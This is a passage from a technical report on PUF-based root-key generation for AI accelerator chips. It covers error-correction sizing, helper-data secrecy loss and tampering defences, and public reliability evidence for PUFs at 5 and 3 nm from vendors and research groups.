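Both designs meet the target, but neither would with the next shorter odd repetition length. Tripling the error rate multiplies the number of cells needed by 2.6.

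The result is sensitive to the estimated error rate. An aged, hot chip might have an error rate of 18 percent, based on the rough sum in the discussion of aging. At that rate, the 13-cell design would fail 45 times in a million, and meeting the target would take 17 cells per bit, or 8,976 cells in all.

Error rates vary from cell to cell. *Helper Data Algorithms for PUF-Based Key Generation* (Delvaux, Gu and colleagues, 2015), a survey of correction methods, shows that the binomial formula still gives the correct average failure rate over many chips if each cell's error rate is an independent draw from the same distribution. But a chip with many nearly balanced cells will fail repeatedly, while most others never fail. A manufacturer therefore needs to test each chip's margin as well as the average failure rate.

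A better decoder can reduce the number of cells needed. A majority vote treats a 7–6 result the same as a 13–0 result, although the second is much more trustworthy. Soft-decision decoders pass the confidence in each result to the next stage. *Secure Key Generation from Biased PUFs* (Maes, van der Leest and colleagues) describes a key generator that combines soft-decision decoding with the same Golay code. It tolerates 15 percent errors with 8 cells per bit instead of 13 while meeting the one-in-a-million target for a 128-bit key. At 8 cells per bit, 22 blocks would take 4,224 cells.

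### What the helper data gives away

Longer repetition makes the key more reliable but also leaves less room for any weakness in the response. If each cell has h bits of min-entropy, a block of n cells starts with n × h bits. Publishing the helper data costs at most n − k of them, where k is 12 for a Golay block. The block is therefore certain to keep at least

- 120h − 108 bits with 5 cells per bit
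- 312h − 300 bits with 13 cells per bit

These expressions reach zero at h = 0.90 and h = 0.96. Below those values, the standard bound does not guarantee that any secrecy remains, however many blocks the designer adds.

A bias of 52 percent, which a casual test might miss, gives h = 0.943. That is too low for the 13-cell design. The 5-cell design keeps at least 5.2 bits per block, or about 115 bits over 22 blocks, which is less than half of the 256 bits the key should have. Because 22 blocks provide only eight bits more than the key needs, the standard bound would support a full 256 bits only if the bias stayed below about 50.1 percent in the 5-cell design and 50.04 percent in the 13-cell design.

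The standard bound is exact for a perfectly random response but overstates the loss for a biased one, so an attacker may not know the key even when the bound guarantees zero bits. Delvaux and colleagues derived the exact loss for repetition codes in their 2015 survey. Helper data for a group of 13 cells narrows the response to two candidates, each the inverse of the other. If cells favor 1, the attacker's best guess is the candidate with more ones. At a bias of 52 percent, this guess is right 55.8 percent of the time, so the group still holds −log₂ 0.558, or 0.84 bits, while the standard bound guarantees only 0.26.

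Applying the exact result to the repetition step, and the standard bound only to the Golay step, gives a much better guarantee at the same 52 percent bias:

| | 5 cells per bit | 13 cells per bit |
|---|---|---|
| Standard bound, 22 blocks | 115 bits | 0 bits |
| Exact repetition loss, 22 blocks | 209 bits | 180 bits |
| Blocks needed for 256 bits | 27 | 32 |
| Cells needed | 3,240 | 9,984 |

The key failure rate rises with the number of blocks but stays below one in a million in both designs. Bijnens and van der Leest give a figure of one kilobyte, or about 8,000 cells, for a 256-bit key. That would be enough for the 13-cell design if the response were perfectly random, but not with this bias. With a soft-decision decoder, the design could fit within a kilobyte despite the bias.

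The 2016 paper by Delvaux and colleagues extends the tighter estimates to longer codes, whose exact loss takes too much work to compute. Its method sorts possible responses from most to least likely and calculates how many of the most likely ones could still be distinguishable from the helper data. For a 127-bit code carrying 64 secret bits, the standard bound falls to zero at a bias of about 70 percent, but the new lower bound still leaves a useful amount of secrecy. The method also covers a simple kind of dependence, in which each bit tends to match its neighbor.

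### Removing the bias

Adding blocks works only if the bias is small. The largest bias in the striped 7-nanometer memory is 58 percent, and at that level even the exact repetition result does not guarantee any secrecy for a 13-cell block.

Maes and colleagues report a wider tolerance for their 8-cell generator. They consider it secure for biases between 41.8 and 58.2 percent if it starts with 180 secret bits for a 128-bit key. They count those bits using Shannon entropy, which measures average unpredictability and gives higher figures than min-entropy. Under the min-entropy calculation used here, the same 15 blocks guarantee only about 24 bits at the edge of that range. The true figure may be higher, but the wider range is unsuitable for a designer who wants a worst-case guarantee.

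The alternative is to remove the bias before applying the code. A method that John von Neumann devised for biased coins takes the cells in pairs, discards 00 and 11, and keeps the first bit of 01 or 10. If each cell is a 1 with probability b, then 01 and 10 both have probability b(1 − b), so the retained bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The chip publishes which pairs it kept, which reveals only whether the two cells in each pair differ.

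Most of the cells go to waste. Maes and colleagues calculate that at a bias of 30 percent, 1,000 balanced bits require 5,334 cells, including a margin for chips with few usable pairs. They cut this to 2,794 by keeping both bits of each retained pair. The second bit is always the opposite of the first, so it adds no secrecy, but the repetition code can use it as another copy. Going back over the discarded pairs in groups of four reduces the overhead further, to about 1.5 cells per bit.

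For a bias as small as 52 percent, extra blocks require fewer cells than the basic pair method, which would raise the 13-cell design from 6,864 cells to about 27,500. Maes and colleagues recommend debiasing when the bias lies outside 40 to 60 percent. Based on the min-entropy figures, switching to debiasing seems worthwhile before the bias reaches those limits.

The method also assumes that both cells in a pair have the same bias, and in a striped memory this depends on which cells the designer pairs. If the first cell is a 1 with 58 percent probability and the second with 42 percent, the pair 10 is nearly twice as likely as 01. The retained bit would then be a 1 about 66 percent of the time, a stronger bias than either cell has alone. The designer should therefore pair cells from the same stripe. Even then, von Neumann's method does not remove dependence between cells.

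### Voting over repeated readings

The chip can also reduce errors before error correction by reading each cell several times and keeping its most common value. This differs from a repetition code, which takes the majority value across different cells in one reading.

Voting works very well on cells that are already fairly stable. A majority vote over five readings cuts a cell's error rate from 5 percent to 0.12 percent, but only from 45 percent to 41 percent in a highly unstable cell. Since a PUF always has a few highly unstable cells, Delvaux and colleagues conclude in their survey that voting is never enough by itself.

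Voting over repeated readings can remove most of the instability caused by noise, but it does not correct cells whose values change with temperature. In *A 553F2 2-Transistor Amplifier-Based Physically Unclonable Function (PUF) with 1.67% Native Instability*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2017) measured a 180-nanometer amplifier PUF. Voting over 11 readings reduced the share of unstable cells from 1.65 to 0.05 percent, but when the temperature varied from −40 to 120 °C, 3.16 percent of the cells changed value even after voting.

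Voting is most useful at enrollment. If a cell is read only once at enrollment and happens to be in its less common state, most later readings of that cell will count as errors. A vote in the factory sets the reference to the cell's usual value, and it needs no extra circuitry on the chip because a tester can do the counting.

During reconstruction, the chip has to keep a running count for each cell. Counting over five readings takes three bits per cell, or about one kilobyte of working memory for 2,640 cells. An amplifier PUF can repeat its readings in microseconds, but an SRAM PUF has to be powered off between readings until the old values fade.

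### Leaving out unstable cells

Masking goes further than voting. During testing, the manufacturer identifies unstable cells and records their positions, and the chip ignores them from then on.

Discarding unreliable cells can greatly reduce the total number needed. In the survey's model, each cell has a fixed skew, and random noise adds to it at every reading. If the noise is one-fifth as large as the typical skew, about 6.3 percent of bits are wrong on average. Correcting them takes seven cells per bit, or 3,696 cells for 22 Golay blocks. Discarding the 35 percent of cells closest to balance reduces the error rate to less than 0.1 percent. The Golay code can then correct the remaining errors without repetition, so 812 cells are enough, including the discarded ones.

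This calculation assumes that each cell's skew is known exactly, but in practice it has to be inferred from readings. Repeated readings at room temperature reveal the noisy cells but not those that will flip when the chip is hot, and testing every chip across the full temperature range is slow and expensive. Yang and colleagues imitated a temperature change by shifting a voltage under the transistors during the test. Their method removed up to 60 percent of the errors at −40 and 120 °C, compared with only 15.6 percent for ordinary room-temperature masking.

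In a 2021 doctoral thesis at Waseda University, *Study on High Stability and Low Energy SRAM-Based Physically Unclonable Function*, Liu used a similar test on a custom 130-nanometer memory. After masking 67.4 percent of the cells, Liu found no errors over a range of temperatures and voltages. At that rate, a 256-bit key takes about 785 cells. Kudva, Sinangil and colleagues (2024) report in *High-Density and Low-Power PUF Designs in 5nm* that masking cut the error rates of two PUF designs 23-fold and 39-fold in a 5-nanometer process.

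Results like these raise the question of whether the chip still needs a code. A 256-bit key without correction fails if any of its bits is wrong. At an error rate of 3.48 × 10⁻⁵, or about 35 wrong bits per million, the probability of failure is

1 − (1 − 3.48 × 10⁻⁵)²⁵⁶ ≈ 0.0089

or about 0.9 percent. One restart in 112 would fail. To meet the one-in-a-million target without a code, the error rate would have to be below about 4 × 10⁻⁹ per bit. Liu's error-free measurements put the rate below 6 × 10⁻⁷, which guarantees only that an uncorrected key would fail less than once in about 6,500 attempts. Even a small code closes this gap. At 3.48 × 10⁻⁵, 22 Golay blocks without repetition would fail less than once in a trillion attempts.

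Masking also requires a stored record of which cells to discard. One bit per cell is compact when the tester discards about half the cells, and a list of positions is shorter when it discards very few or nearly all. Delvaux and colleagues disproved the common assumption that such a record reveals nothing. Even in a biased PUF, the cells closest to balance are split almost evenly between the two values, so discarding them removes a larger share of the less common value and leaves the remaining cells more biased. In the example above, discarding 35 percent of the cells would increase a bias of 52 percent to 52.8 percent. This increase is acceptable because a code without repetition tolerates far more bias.

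Index-based selection avoids that bias by choosing the value as well as the cell. To store a 1 or a 0, the chip searches a small group of response bits and publishes the position of the strongest bit with that value. If the bits are independent and share the same bias, the position carries no information about the value.

In *Performance Metrics and Empirical Results of a PUF Cryptographic Key Generation ASIC*, Yu, Sowell and colleagues tested key generation on 130-nanometer ring-oscillator PUFs. They chose each bit from 16 candidates, then applied a code that corrects up to 6 errors in 63 bits. More than 1.75 million blocks from 133 PUFs all decoded correctly. Some tests varied the voltage by up to 20 percent from normal, while others combined temperatures from −65 to 125 °C with voltages up to 10 percent from normal. No block needed more than three corrections. This margin is better evidence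 of reliability than the lack of failures, because 1.75 million successes cannot rule out a failure rate slightly above one in a million. The tests did not include aging.

### How large the decoder is

Liu shares Bhargava and Mai's concern about the overhead of error correction, as do He, Li and colleagues in *ASCH-PUF* (2023). Both are designing for small connected devices, where a few thousand logic gates can matter.

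Published circuits are small by the standards of an accelerator:

- On a 90-nanometer FPGA, a soft-decision decoder and hash for a 128-bit key fit in 237 slices, the FPGA's basic blocks of logic. They take 10,298 clock cycles, or 205 microseconds at 50.2 megahertz.
- On a 45-nanometer FPGA, a complete generator for a 128-bit key takes 1,162 slices and 5.62 milliseconds. The ring oscillators account for 82 percent of the slices, leaving only about 210 for correction and hashing.
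- At 65 nanometers, a design that strengthens its cells instead of correcting errors produces a 128-bit key in 1.15 microseconds, so most of the delay in the other designs is avoidable.
- In the 130-nanometer chips of Yu and colleagues, a bank of 128 oscillators is equivalent to 768 simple gates. In simulation, each oscillator used between 50 and 310 microwatts, depending on the design.

FPGA slices do not convert neatly into transistors, so this estimate is deliberately generous. It assumes that the decoder, hash and control logic take 100,000 gates of four transistors each, or 400,000 transistors. The largest design above, with 9,984 six-transistor cells, adds about 60,000. The total of 460,000 is equivalent to about one in every 170,000 of the 80 billion transistors on Nvidia's H100.

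Power and delay matter just as little, because the accelerator needs to reconstruct its key only when it starts. A decoder that drew 100 milliwatts for 10 milliseconds would use one millijoule, which an accelerator running at a kilowatt consumes in a microsecond.

An accelerator designer can therefore use a much stronger code than a smart card designer would. Doubling the number of cells adds almost no silicon area and protects against a higher error rate than expected. The stronger code should come with enough extra blocks or debiasing to make up for the lost secrecy, because longer repetition alone makes the entropy problem worse.

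### Where the helper data is kept

The 5-cell design produces 330 bytes of helper data for 22 blocks, and the 13-cell design produces 1,248 bytes for 32 blocks. Masks or lists of retained pairs add to this. The data can be stored in flash memory on the accelerator's circuit board, on a server or in the chip's own fuses.

Helper data is hardest to alter when it is stored in fuses, but it takes 10 to 39 times as many fuses as a 256-bit secret would. Reading the fuses does not reveal the key, as it would if they held the secret itself. Flash is cheap and easy to replace, but anyone with access to the board can erase or change its contents. A server can keep a backup, but the chip then has to start and connect to the network before it has its root key. If every copy of the helper data is lost, the root key cannot be recovered.

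Designers normally assume that an attacker can read the helper data, and the entropy calculations allow for that. They do not allow for an attacker who can change the data and watch whether the chip still works. The 2015 survey describes several such attacks:

- If the chip publishes the positions of selected cells, an attacker can replace one position with that of a neighboring cell. If the key still works every time, the two cells hold the same value. Repeating this can reveal the whole response except for one remaining bit, which takes two guesses.
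- Flipping one bit of code-offset helper data adds an error to the reading. By measuring how much more often reconstruction fails, an attacker can estimate how reliable that cell is, though this takes many attempts.
- With some codes, an attacker can work on one block at a time. For 22 blocks of 12 bits, this reduces the search from 2²⁶⁴ possibilities to about 90,000. Linear codes, including the Golay and repetition codes, resist this attack, but soft-decision decoders that read each cell's error rate from the helper data may not.
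- If the chip uses the corrected bits directly as a key without hashing them, an attacker can change chosen bits of the key by changing the helper data.

The hashed, hard-decision design in the worked example avoids the worst of these attacks, but masking would bring back the danger from altered positions.

A simple defense is to store a single hash computed over both the root key and the helper data. After each reconstruction, the chip recomputes the hash and stops if it does not match the stored one. This catches both tampering and ordinary decoding failures. A hash of the key alone is not enough, because an attacker can still make changes to the helper data that leave the key intact and learn from which ones succeed.

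The manufacturer can instead sign the helper data, and the chip can check the signature before it starts decoding. This also protects against an attacker who feeds altered data to the decoder while measuring its power consumption. Delvaux and colleagues consider signatures resource-intensive for small devices, and the chip has to hold the manufacturer's public key where nobody can replace it. An accelerator that checks signed firmware at startup already has the necessary circuit and a protected public key. Rambus promotes encrypting the helper data as a protection against tampering. Encryption hides the data but does not necessarily reveal changes to it, and the decryption key cannot come from the same PUF, because the chip needs the decrypted helper data to reconstruct the PUF's key.

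The chip should also block further enrollment once it leaves the factory. Each new enrollment from a fresh, noisy reading shows which cells have changed, and an attacker who sees helper data from enough enrollments can estimate every cell's error rate. In a biased PUF, these error rates reveal more about the response than one set of helper data does. The 2016 paper used this to refute a security claim for protocols in which the chip sends new helper data every time it identifies itself. If a chip needs new helper data later, it can generate the data from the corrected response instead of a fresh reading. With a linear code, this reveals nothing beyond what the original helper data did.

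## What has been measured and qualified at 5 and 3 nanometers

Nobody appears to have published a worst-case error rate for an SRAM PUF at 5 or 3 nanometers, and designers need that rate to choose an error-correcting code. The most advanced memory with public measurements is the 7-nanometer SRAM in the Xilinx chip. Other kinds of PUF have reached the newer nodes. Engineers presented two designs at 5 nanometers and one at 3 at ISSCC 2024, a leading conference on chip circuits, and eMemory has announced several products on these nodes. Company announcements mostly use words such as "available", "qualified" and "approved", which can be based on very different amounts of evidence.

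### Five claims about a node

Availability at a node is the easiest claim for a PUF vendor to make, and it means only that the vendor will license the PUF there. A vendor of soft IP can make this claim before anyone has built a chip with the PUF on that process. ICTK's statement that its via PUF works at 5 nanometers is this kind of claim.

A design is silicon-proven once it has worked on a manufactured chip. To get that chip, the designers send the finished layout to the foundry, a step called tape-out, and then wait months for manufacturing. If they publish their measurements, outsiders can see how often the bits were wrong and under what conditions. But a few test chips may all come from one batch of wafers, and the foundry may still be adjusting the process.

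A qualified design has passed a defined set of reliability tests on a named process. Foundries have programs, such as TSMC's TSMC9000, for assessing licensed designs. Vendors' announcements seldom list the tests or give the results, so a buyer has to check which item passed.

Volume production can reveal defects too rare to appear in a few hundred test chips, but outsiders learn little from it unless the vendor names the node and reports how many chips failed. A security certificate covers how well the design resists attackers, so a PUF can receive one without any evidence that its bits will stay the same for five years.

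An SRAM PUF could therefore be certified and used in a billion devices even though nobody has measured it at 3 nanometers, while a test chip with excellent results at 3 nanometers might never be for sale.

### What an operating life test shows about a PUF

Most reliability programs include a high-temperature operating life test, or HTOL. In the usual version, based on JEDEC standards, engineers take 77 chips from each of three production lots and run them for 1,000 hours, with the silicon at 125 °C or hotter and the supply voltage at or above its rated maximum. They check the chips before, during and after the run, and the design passes if none of the 231 chips fails. Even then, the true share of failing chips could be as high as 1.3 percent at 95 percent confidence.

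An ordinary memory fails the test if it stops storing data correctly. To test a PUF, engineers have to compare each chip's later responses with its enrolled one, preferably at the hottest and coldest temperatures the chip will face. They also have to choose what data the cells hold during the six-week test. Test patterns that keep changing the data age both halves of an SRAM cell about equally, while a PUF block that keeps its start-up values ages only in the direction that makes those values less stable. A foundry's SRAM passing HTOL is therefore weak evidence that the PUF will remain reliable.

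The length of use that the test represents depends on the aging mechanism. Reliability engineers often assume an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts, which means that heat speeds up aging a great deal. The model that Masoumian and colleagues used for SRAM PUFs is much less sensitive to heat and more sensitive to voltage. For an accelerator that normally runs at 75 °C, the two give very different answers:

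| Assumption | Use at 75 °C represented by 1,000 hours at 125 °C |
|---|---|
| Activation energy of 0.7 eV, normal voltage | 2.1 years |
| SRAM PUF model, normal voltage | 2 months |
| SRAM PUF model, voltage 10% above normal | 7 months |

Seven months is short, but the designer can still extrapolate from the result if the testers record error rates and not just a pass. Under the fourth-root rule, five years of use shift the transistors' thresholds about 1.7 times as far as seven months do. If the error rate rose by 4 percentage points in the test, the designer could expect a rise of roughly 7 points over five years.

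For an oxide-breakdown PUF, the main question is whether the unbroken oxides stay intact. Each was under the same high voltage as its neighbor until the neighbor broke down, so it may already contain some traps. An HTOL test would show whether normal operation eventually breaks down the unbroken oxide too, and whether the leakage path in the broken one remains easy to detect.

### Nvidia's 5-nanometer designs

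The masking results at 5 nanometers come from Kudva and colleagues at Nvidia, whose H100 accelerator relies on keys fused into the chip. Their paper is evidence that Nvidia has built and measured PUFs on a leading-edge process, but not that any Nvidia product contains one.

In this scheme, the chip stores its helper data in on-chip fuses. Helper data size and decoder complexity grow faster than the error rate, so removing unstable cells first reduces both. An accelerator has plenty of room for a decoder, but using fewer fuses may still be worthwhile.

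Earlier methods found unstable cells by changing the supply voltage, the voltage under the transistors or the capacitance in the circuit. Kudva and colleagues consider these methods inconvenient on advanced processes, where the design rules are strict and a transistor's behavior depends on the shapes around it. Instead, they inject a small electrical disturbance into one stage of the PUF cell. If the disturbance changes a cell's output, changes in temperature, supply voltage or age are likely to change it too, so the chip leaves that cell out of the key.

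NVIDIA's patent *Detection and mitigation of unstable cells in unclonable cell array* describes an amplifier cell that works this way, although it may not be the one on the 5-nanometer chips. During testing, an extra signal pushes the first inverter's voltage one way and then the other, much as in the cell that Lee and colleagues designed. The signal passes through an adjustable resistance, which a four-bit code sets to one of 16 levels. A low resistance gives a strong push and rejects many cells, while a high one rejects only the least stable. This lets the manufacturer choose how many cells to give up for greater stability.

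The patent covers both storing a list of the unstable cells and repeating the test whenever the chip needs its key. Storing the list seems safer for a root key, because a repeated test on a hot or aged chip might reject different cells, which would change the key.

Masking cut the error rates of the two 5-nanometer designs 23-fold and 39-fold, but how many errors remain depends on the starting rate. If 2 percent of the bits were wrong before masking, a 39-fold reduction would leave 0.05 percent wrong, and about one 256-bit reading in eight would still contain an error. Kudva and colleagues present masking as a way to simplify error correction, so they still expect the chip to need an error-correcting code.

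### A 3-nanometer PUF that can destroy itself

*3nm Physical Unclonable Function with Multi-Mode Self-Destruction* (Hunt-Schroeder, Lin-Butler and colleagues, 2024) describes a PUF that can permanently erase its own key. Hunt-Schroeder was both a doctoral student at the University of Vermont and a senior staff manager at Marvell, which designs custom data-center chips, including AI accelerators, for other companies.

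Hunt-Schroeder's research at Vermont covered test chips made in GlobalFoundries' 12-nanometer process and TSMC's 5- and 3-nanometer processes. The main circuit was a pre-amplifier PUF, which enlarges the small mismatch between transistors before the cell settles on a 0 or a 1. The research also produced a way to identify stable cells under a single test condition, so the manufacturer would not have to heat and cool every chip. Another technique strengthens the cells by deliberately aging them, so the chip does not need a stored list of the stable ones.

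With an error rate of 3.48 × 10⁻⁵, the PUF still needs a small error-correcting code, as calculated earlier. This rate is much lower than the maximum error rates of 10 to 14 percent for FinFET SRAM PUFs, but those came from ordinary memories whose weak cells were still in use.

The self-destruct feature raises the transistors' voltage from its normal level of less than 1 volt to 2.5 volts, according to Columbia Electrical Engineering's *Self-Destructing Circuits and More Security Schemes*. The higher voltage drives more current through the longest wires, which pushes metal atoms out of place until the wires break. It also breaks down the insulators under the transistors' gates, causing short circuits. An oxide-breakdown PUF uses the same kind of insulator damage to create its key.

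Marvell's *self destructing encryption keys and static and dynamic entropy in one chip* presents self-destruction as a response to a compromised chip or key. Hunt-Schroeder later showed a related circuit at a defense electronics conference, with one chip serving as both a PUF and a random number generator. The conference results show that a PUF can work at 3 nanometers. To use one in a product, a company would still need a licensable version and tests of its reliability over the chip's intended life.

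### Which eMemory products have qualified

eMemory has announced qualification on TSMC processes at both 5 and 3 nanometers. The announcements at 5 nanometers include the PUF. eMemory (2023) reported that a "security-enhanced" version of NeoFuse, its antifuse memory, had qualified on N5, and that this version integrates a PUF. The company used similar wording for N4P in January 2024. In an announcement for the older N6 process, eMemory had explained that the security-enhanced product combines a NeoFuse memory with NeoPUF, its oxide-breakdown PUF.

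In its June 2025 announcement for N3P, however, eMemory (2025) named ordinary NeoFuse as the qualified product. It described the version with NeoPUF as building on that memory and wrote that both versions comply with TSMC9000 quality standards, but it did not say that the PUF version had qualified on N3P. A buyer should treat the memory as qualified there and ask eMemory for the PUF's own test report.

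The memory's qualification is still relevant to the PUF because both depend on broken oxides staying broken and intact ones staying intact, and both need circuits that can deliver a high voltage at 3 nanometers. But the memory tests would not show whether the two oxides in a PUF cell are equally likely to break, or how often both break. Those properties determine how hard the key is to guess, and they could change from node to node.

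The published specifications are brief. The N3P memory holds up to 163,840 bits and works at 0.55 to 0.96 volts. eMemory says the security-enhanced version supports error correction and voting, sensible precautions even for a very stable PUF.

eMemory gives a maximum temperature of 150 °C for N5 and N4P. *Optimal OTP for Advanced Node and Emerging Applications*, by eMemory's Joey Lee, gives a lower limit of −40 °C for N4P and reports that the product has also qualified on N5A, TSMC's 5-nanometer process for cars. The N5A version has full redundancy, spare capacity for error correction and a design based partly on aging simulations. None of these announcements includes error rates from before and after an HTOL test.

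Designers can roughly estimate how long qualification takes from eMemory's dates. The company taped out its N4P product in January 2023 and announced its qualification a year later. It scheduled the N3P tape-out for the first quarter of 2024 and announced qualification in June 2025, about 15 to 18 months later. An accelerator company that wants to use a new process as soon as it opens may have to commit to the PUF before qualification is complete.

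Evidence of production is stronger on older nodes. In September 2025, eMemory (2025) reported stable production of NeoFuse on N7 and N6 but only "design wins" on N5, N5A, N4P and N3P. A design win means a customer has chosen the product, which can happen long before the customer's chip ships. Three months earlier, eMemory had said several N3P customers were approaching mass production.

Newer financial results suggest that PUF production has grown since then. In its investor call for the second quarter of 2026, eMemory (2026) reported that PUF-based products brought in 10.9 percent of revenue, or about 120 million New Taiwan dollars. Chip companies generally pay royalties on the chips they manufacture, and royalties from these products were more than 17 times as high as a year earlier, though the base was small. The chairman, Charles Hsu, said that many of the advanced chips using the company's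 security products are on nodes such as 3 nanometers, but eMemory did not break down the PUF royalties by node.

### SRAM PUFs on every node

Synopsys makes a broader claim than eMemory. *Industry's First Certified Automotive-Grade PUF* (Neustadter, Schrijen and Simons, 2026) repeats the company's position that one design works on every process without requalification. The striped 7- and 14-nanometer memories showed that this is reasonable for the controller but not for the memory cells. The paper cites extensive tests from −40 to 150 °C and "decades of accelerated silicon aging", but gives no error rate for any named node.

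They also point to more than 1.5 billion devices that contain the technology. In February 2024, Intrinsic ID (2024) put the number at more than 650 million. If the two counts are comparable, over half of the devices entered use within the past two and a half years and are too new to be evidence of a five-year life. The total includes many kinds of products on unnamed nodes, and neither company says how many devices failed to recover their keys.

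The 2024 figure comes from Intrinsic ID's announcement that it had joined Intel Foundry's alliance of design suppliers to make its PUF available to Intel's manufacturing customers, including those using the most advanced nodes. But the only deployment it reported on an Intel process was on Intel 16, a FinFET process several generations behind the leading edge.

### Samsung's fuller record at 28 nanometers

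A 2020 Samsung PUF design for cars has a more complete reliability report, which gives the test conditions, the aging period and the error rate that the error-correcting code can tolerate. The results cannot predict how a FinFET PUF will age, because the design uses 28-nanometer FD-SOI, a process that builds flat transistors on a thin layer of silicon above an insulator.

According to EIS's *ISSCC* (2020), a trade-press account of the conference paper, the circuit generates each bit by comparing the threshold voltages of two NAND logic gates. Samsung measures every pair several times at different temperatures and discards the roughly 25 percent whose difference is too small compared with the noise. Majority voting and an error-correcting code handle the remaining errors.

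Samsung first set the number of failures it would accept. A chip that generates a key every second for 15 years does so about 473 million times. At a failure rate of 2.11 × 10⁻¹⁵ per key, about one chip in a million would fail even once in that time. The code can meet this target if no more than 8.62 percent of the bits from the selected pairs are wrong.

The design operates with its silicon at −40 to 150 °C and meets Grade 1 of AEC-Q100, a set of qualification tests for car electronics that includes an HTOL test. Samsung put the key failure rate under the worst conditions at 1.41 × 10⁻⁶⁴ after high-temperature aging meant to represent 15 years. A rate that low can't be measured directly, so Samsung must have calculated it from the bit errors. Some other part of the chip would almost certainly fail first, but the rate implies that bit errors after aging were far below the 8.62 percent limit,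 and an accelerator designer would want to know that margin.

Samsung also planned for faults outside the PUF. The chip stores a check value to confirm each new key. While a key is in use, the chip keeps three copies of it so that a majority vote can override a damaged one. A timer raises an alarm if key generation takes too long.

Samsung was not alone in reporting long-term estimates. Lee and colleagues cite a 2016 paper on a 40-nanometer ReRAM PUF whose title gives an error rate below 0.5 percent after 10 years at 125 °C. Such estimates are therefore possible for quite different kinds of PUF, and a lack of suitable tests does not explain their absence at 5 and 3 nanometers.

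### What the security certificates cover

Vendors advertise many PUF products as certified under PSA Certified, a security program Arm co-founded, or SESIP, a related evaluation standard for connected devices. Intrinsic ID's *QuiddiKey 300* describes the first licensed design to receive PSA Certified Level 3 as a root-of-trust component. Level 3 means substantial protection against software and hardware attacks.

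QuiddiKey 300, a circuit of 51,000 to 81,000 gates, is only the controller for an SRAM PUF. A company could therefore use the certified controller on a 3-nanometer chip whose memory start-up values no one has tested. The certificate can shorten the finished chip's evaluation, but the chip needs its own evaluation to reach Level 3.

PUFsecurity's *The Ideal Crypto Coprocessor with Root of Trust* (2024) announced Level 3 component certificates under both programs for PUFcc, which combines a PUF-based root of trust with encryption circuits. Neustadter and colleagues list the same certificates for Synopsys' technology. Their new product also complies with ISO 26262, a car safety standard that requires a design to detect and handle hardware faults. That requirement makes the standard more relevant to reliability, but a buyer cannot tell from compliance how many PUF bits will change on a given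 process.

In October 2026, PUFsecurity (2026) announced that PUFrt, its hardware root of trust, had passed a review under OCP S.A.F.E., a program of the Open Compute Project, in which data-center operators and their suppliers share hardware designs. According to the security company NCC Group, a vendor hires an approved reviewer, receives a detailed report and can fix problems before a retest. Publishing a short version of the report is optional unless the vendor wants to claim the endorsement, which applies to one combination of product and firmware.

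PUFrt received a Scope 3 review, which IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Cybersecurity Services* (2026) defines as an assessment of resistance to physical attack. Reviewers may try to extract secrets by measuring a chip's power use or other emissions. They may also try fault injection, which means disturbing the chip while it runs to cause errors an attacker could exploit.

Tetrel Security completed the review on July 29 and reported two weaknesses, both involving fault injection. According to EconoTimes' *PUFsecurity’s PUFrt Gains OCP Approval With Two Low-Severity Findings* (2026), injected faults could change the settings that hide stored bits and so expose those bits. In a small percentage of attempts, the faults permanently changed bits in the antifuse memory or the PUF. Tetrel also warned that faults might make the random number generator repeat its output, though it had not observed this.

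Each weakness received a severity score of 1.0 out of 10, and Tetrel said exploiting either would take considerable specialist effort. *PUFsecurity secures OCP SAFE approval for PUFrt semiconductor IP*, the company's account in Design & Reuse, mentions the approval and the attacks the review covered, but neither weakness. The permanent changes matter to accelerator designers because even one altered PUF bit would change the root key unless the chip corrected it.

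The approval applies to version PM30C2 with firmware version 8. PUFrt contains a hard macro that eMemory redesigns for each process, and faults can affect a new layout differently. So a buyer using another node should ask whether the approved version has the same macro as theirs.

### Gate-all-around transistors

Foundries are replacing FinFETs with gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate surrounds thin horizontal sheets of silicon. Samsung made the change at 3 nanometers and TSMC at 2. This structure introduces new sources of mismatch, such as differences in sheet thickness, so PUF designers cannot assume that FinFET error rates still apply.

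At least one PUF has been designed at 3 nanometers. Lee and colleagues cite a 2025 ISSCC paper by Karpinskyy and colleagues on a design with both gate-all-around and FinFET versions. Karpinskyy had also worked on Samsung's earlier PUFs. The paper's title refers to "Vth-tilting", which means deliberately shifting a threshold voltage. Lee and colleagues use this method to find unstable cells in their own 65-nanometer design.

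There appear to be no published PUF measurements at 2 nanometers. eMemory was working on a product for TSMC's N2P process in September 2025, and in its investor call on the second quarter of 2026 it said it was still developing and qualifying memory and PUF products for 2-nanometer gate-all-around processes and later nodes. If these take as long as the N3P memory did, they will be qualified more than a year after tape-out.

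### The public record by node

The table includes the older nodes for comparison. "None known" means no multi-year aging results appear to be public, though the vendor or foundry may have some.

| Node | PUF type | Public evidence | Multi-year aging data | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm FD-SOI | Pairs of NAND gates | Key failure rates at −40 to 150 °C | Accelerated test representing 15 years | EIS |
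| Intel 16 | SRAM | Vendor reports deployment | None known | Intrinsic ID |
| 14 nm | SRAM | Measured error rates, plus 18 weeks at 75 °C | None known | Masoumian and colleagues |
| 7 nm | SRAM | Measured error rates of up to 11% | None known | Delft and Intrinsic ID researchers |
| 5 nm | Nvidia research designs | Errors cut 23-fold and 39-fold by masking | None known | Kudva and colleagues |
| TSMC N5 and N4P | Oxide breakdown | Vendor reports qualification, including the PUF | None known | eMemory |
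| TSMC N3P | Oxide breakdown | Vendor reports qualification of the antifuse memory | None known | eMemory |
| 3 nm | Self-destructing research design | Bit error rate of 3.48 × 10⁻⁵ | None known | Hunt-Schroeder and colleagues |
| 3 nm gate-all-around and FinFET | Threshold tilting | Conference paper in 2025 | None known | Lee and colleagues |
| 5 nm and below | SRAM | Vendor says the design works on every node | None known | Neustadter and colleagues |
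| 2 nm gate-all-around | Oxide breakdown | In development | None known | eMemory |

An accelerator company could collect much of the missing data itself. If it makes a test chip before the final product, it can read the SRAM's start-up values across the full temperature range at little extra cost. It can then run a high-temperature operating life (HTOL) test with some chips holding their start-up values and others holding the inverse. From the results, the company could calculate its own memory's error rate and estimate how fast that rate will rise.

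The finished accelerators can supply the rest of the data. A decoder can count the bits it corrects at each restart, and Neustadter and colleagues list PUF monitoring among the features of Synopsys' product. An operator that recorded this count, together with temperature and hours of use, would see errors increasing long before any chip lost its key. The chip should release the count only after the helper data has passed its integrity check, because revealing it earlier would make the attacks on helper data described above much easier.

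## Fitting a PUF into an accelerator design

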